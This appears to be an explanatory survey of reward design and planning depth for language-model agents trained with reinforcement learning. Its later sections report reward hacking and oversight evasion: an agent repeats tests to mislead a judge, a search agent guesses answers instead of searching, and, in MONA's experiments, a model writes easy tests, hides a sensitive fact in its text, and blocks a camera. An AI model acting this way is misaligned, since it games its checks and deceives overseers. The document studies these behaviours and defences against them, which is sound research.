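A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It makes every action in an above-average attempt more likely and every action in a below-average attempt less likely. If an attempt falls below average because of one fatal step, GRPO also makes its 39 sensible steps less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that task.

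### Task length and planning depth

An agent can complete a 200-step task without looking 200 steps ahead. The corridor planner with exact leaf values needed to look only one step ahead, however long the corridor was. A language model may likewise choose a reasonable next step, read the result and choose again.

In *InfoFlow*, Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025) let a trained search agent take up to 16 turns instead of 4, and its accuracy on a set of hard questions rose from 11.2% to 22.8%. The extra turns gave the agent more chances to find information, but the number of turns doesn't measure how far ahead it planned at any one of them.

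Researchers have to infer planning depth from what a model writes or computes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier studies looked for information about a word or move a fixed distance ahead, so the experimenter chose the planning horizon. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that the horizon depends on the task, so describing a model's horizon with a single number would be misleading.

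### Lookahead in written reasoning

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the four-in-a-row variant used in the studies of human planning depth. They analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. Another language model turned each trace into a tree of the moves the playing model had considered.

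The deepest line in a trace averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 half-moves, depending on the model. Estimates for people range from 4 to 6, but they come from a fitted model and aren't strictly comparable. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, searching deeper had no detectable effect on how often a model won.

The models also seemed not to use much of the lookahead they wrote. Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −3. Move B looks worth 2 and falls only to 1. A player who uses the lookahead chooses B, and one who ignores it chooses A. Chen and colleagues fitted two formulas to the models' moves, one that accounted for the opponent's replies and one that ignored them. The formula that ignored replies predicted the moves better for every language model tested. When the formulas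 disagreed and one of them was right, the formula that ignored replies was right in 1,236 cases and the other in 512.

For three models, the researchers then deleted parts of the reasoning and let the model choose again. Deleting the conclusion and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well made almost no further difference.

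This is good evidence that the deeper text mattered little in this game. It is weaker evidence about the models' whole calculation, because a model can still work out the deleted replies internally, much as Leela's policy network calculates later moves without writing anything. A restored paragraph may also contain a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead.

Written plans can also be wrong about the current state. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model, trained on a three-by-three board game, that chose an optimal move but justified it with a plan in which the opponent replied on an occupied square.

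### Lookahead without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far models can plan within the single calculation that produces an answer. The model sees a list of links that form several equally long branches from one starting point. Given the end of one branch, it must name the first node on that branch. The branches look alike from the starting point, so the model has to follow the links.

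Each trained model learned only from correct final answers, on branches of a single length. A small network trained from scratch reached up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off. Newer models may do better.

Models trained directly on six-step branches never did better than guessing. But some models that had learned the method on shorter branches could apply it to branches of up to eight steps. When models were shown during training how to write out the path backwards from the target, they solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

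With guidance on intermediate steps, the models could therefore carry out a longer search than they could learn from final answers alone. However, the training showed them every step of the solution, which is much more help than a reward for reaching a milestone. It also used supervised learning, so the result applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

### Weighted subgoals for a search agent

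InfoFlow trains agents to answer questions that require a chain of searches. To find where the director of a certain film was born, for example, an agent may first have to identify the film and then the director. Luo and colleagues treat such intermediate answers as subgoals and give each a weight, with the weights for a question adding up to 1. The reward for an attempt is

R = R_final + 0.3 × (sum of the weights of the subgoals solved).

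R_final is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an attempt solves subgoals with weights 0.5 and 0.3 but gives a wrong answer, it earns 0.24. A wrong answer earns at most 0.3, while a correct one earns at least 1. Each subgoal counts once, so finding the same fact again earns nothing.

The factor of 0.3 limits the influence of subgoals less than it seems to. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt gives a wrong answer, all the rewards come from subgoals, and the 0.3 cancels out. It also cancels out if every answer is correct. In both cases, a factor of 0.03 would have almost the same effect. The factor limits the influence of subgoals only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. Similarly, shrinking the repeatable bonus didn't get the corridor planner out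 of cell 4.

The ablation removed one part of the system at a time. The table gives accuracy on seven ordinary question sets, on the harder BrowseComp-Plus, and on questions like those used in training.

| Version of InfoFlow | Ordinary questions | BrowseComp-Plus | Questions like those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 46.2% | 23.2% | 47.8% |
| Without subgoal rewards | 44.9% | 21.4% | 44.5% |
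| Without search hints during training | 45.8% | 20.1% | 42.1% |
| Without first imitating successful runs | 38.4% | 10.2% | 32.5% |

Subgoal rewards helped on all three tests, but the gains were small. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 1.8-point gain is about 15 of 830 questions, and the table gives no margins of error. Imitating successful runs before reinforcement learning made a much larger difference.

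### Milestones for web agents

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained agents to complete tasks on websites, such as finding an order or copying a code repository. Their method, MiRA, works as follows:

1. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a list of subgoals for each task, and a checker judges when the agent has completed them.
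2. The program gives every step of a successful run a progress score between 0 and 1. If the agent completes the second of three subgoals at step 4 and finishes at step 9, step 7 scores about 0.87.
3. A network learns to predict these scores from the agent's history and current page.
4. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives a bonus proportional to the change in predicted progress, in addition to the reward for completing the task.

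The bonus resembles potential-based shaping but leaves out the discount factor, and its potential changes during training, so the guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies doesn't apply. A separate value function predicts only whether the agent will complete the task.

Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, completed 43.0% of 165 test tasks after training with MiRA. It completed 35.1%, about 13 fewer tasks, after training with WebRL, an earlier method that rewards only completed tasks. The untrained model completed 6.4%, and imitation alone raised this to 30.9%, so most of the total improvement came before any milestone rewards.

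Wang and colleagues also checked how well their subgoals matched success. Of the runs that completed every subgoal, 79% completed the task, but only 60% of successful runs had completed every subgoal. Completing every subgoal is therefore a proxy for success, and an agent that had to do so would sometimes do unnecessary work. The fraction of subgoals completed was a better guide, because success became steadily more likely as it rose.

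### Milestones found by comparing attempts

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for milestones without using a larger model to suggest them. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the program combines the attempts into a graph of the states visited. Like McGovern and Barto's program, it looks for milestones among the states that successful attempts visited.

A state scores higher if attempts that pass through it succeed more often than average. If half of all attempts succeed but three of the four that visit a state do, that state gets credit for the extra 25 percentage points. A state also scores higher if many successful attempts share it and if it has many connections. A full version then checks whether the action leading to the state made progress and did better than other actions from the same place.

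The tests used ALFWorld, which has text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop. The starting point was GraphGPO, which gives more credit to actions that lead to states closer to success on the graph.

| Training method | ALFWorld, new settings | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by their scores | 90.9% | 77.2% |
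| Full version | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Adding milestones indiscriminately gave slightly lower scores than adding none. The gain came from selecting and weighting them, much as choosing the right steps to reward helped the flat learner RSIQL. Most of these averages cover three rounds of testing, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

MileGPO rewards an action for approaching a milestone but doesn't penalise one for moving away. The bicycle agent learned to ride in circles because its reward had the same asymmetry. In MileGPO, however, an action's milestone credit covers only that step, and training compares the action with others from the same state. So an action that moves away from a milestone gets no milestone credit for a later return.

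### Ways to exploit a step reward

Rewards for intermediate steps can encourage work that only looks useful. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a software agent rewarded for repeatedly trying to fix and retest its code. A language model judges whether the agent has done this, and the agent can mislead it by running the same test several times. The proposed remedy adds a separate score for each tool call, which is −1 for patterns like pointless repetition and 0 otherwise. Since this score is never positive, the agent can't accumulate reward from it.

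Search agents can take a similar shortcut, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls tool-call hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an agent that calls a search tool as required but then guesses the answer from what it already knew. That paper also notes that judging only the final state leaves the agent free to take shortcuts along the way, so neither intermediate nor final rewards are safe on their own.

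*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that adding up the step scores during training is a main cause of exploitation, and that using the lowest future score instead greatly reduces it. Suppose three steps score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, for a total of 1.7. Adding five pointless steps that each score 0.9 would raise the total to 6.2 but leave the lowest score at 0.2.

### Short-horizon training with an overseer's approval

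Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deliberately shorten the horizon over which an agent learns. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a reward several steps in advance. If the reward is flawed, the agent may learn a multi-step strategy that people don't recognise as cheating. MONA credits an action at step t only with

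r_t + a_t,

where r_t is the immediate reward and a_t is the overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be in the future, without waiting to see what it leads to.

In MONA, approval acts as the leaf value for a planner that looks one step ahead. Unlike temporal-difference learning, MONA doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps, because doing so could let a flawed reward teach the agent to prepare an exploit.

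The paper tests the method in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model writes tests for a programming task, then writes code and earns a reward if the code passes. With ordinary training, it learns to write tests that are easy to pass. With MONA, the overseer judges the tests themselves.
- **Reviewing loan applications.** The model writes an intermediate text about the application and then makes a decision. The reward is biased, so it pays to pass on a sensitive fact that the text isn't supposed to reveal. Ordinary training encourages the model to hide the fact in the text, and MONA removes the incentive to prepare the later decision in this way.
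- **Pushing boxes.** In a grid world, the agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. With ordinary training, it learns to block the camera and push in more boxes. With MONA, it pushes in one box as intended.

In these tests MONA prevented the multi-step exploits without the researchers having to detect them first. The agents earned less of the flawed reward, which isn't a drawback in itself. The drawback is that MONA would keep discouraging a good action that looks useless to the overseer, while ordinary training could discover the action's value from later success. The experiments are too small to show how much this would reduce performance on long practical tasks. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting the reward or the approval within a single step.

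### When the final reward is enough

Training on final answers alone has worked well in several settings. DeepSeek-AI's 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1 describes a version, R1-Zero, that learned from rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The developers also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but found it hard to define a step, to judge whether it was correct, and to stop the model from exploiting the judge.

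Final rewards can also train agents that act over many steps. In results that Qian and colleagues take from an earlier paper, a model that completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks when prompted completed 77.9% after training with GRPO. On WebShop, it went from 5.2% to 71.4%.

This is possible when the base model occasionally succeeds. If the model had a 4.1% chance of success on every task, a group of eight attempts would include at least one success about 28% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, that would fall below 1%, and almost every group would provide no signal. Imitation helped InfoFlow for the same reason. It reduced the share of questions on which the smaller agent failed all four attempts from 77% to 46%.

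Other properties of a base model matter besides its success rate. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained two three-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The main reward depended on whether the final equation was correct. With the same training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

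The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning failed attempts, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. To make 75 from 3, 5 and 20, for example, a player can work backwards by dividing 75 by 3, which gives the subgoal of making 25. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed these habits more often.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference by first training Llama on examples that contained them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, so the model benefited more from the habits than from correct answers.

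However, setting subgoals may not have been the habit that mattered most. When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning made checking and abandoning failed attempts more common, and setting subgoals and working backwards less common. Countdown puzzles are short enough to solve by trying combinations and checking them. Trial and error takes longer on tasks with hundreds of steps, so subgoals may be more useful there.
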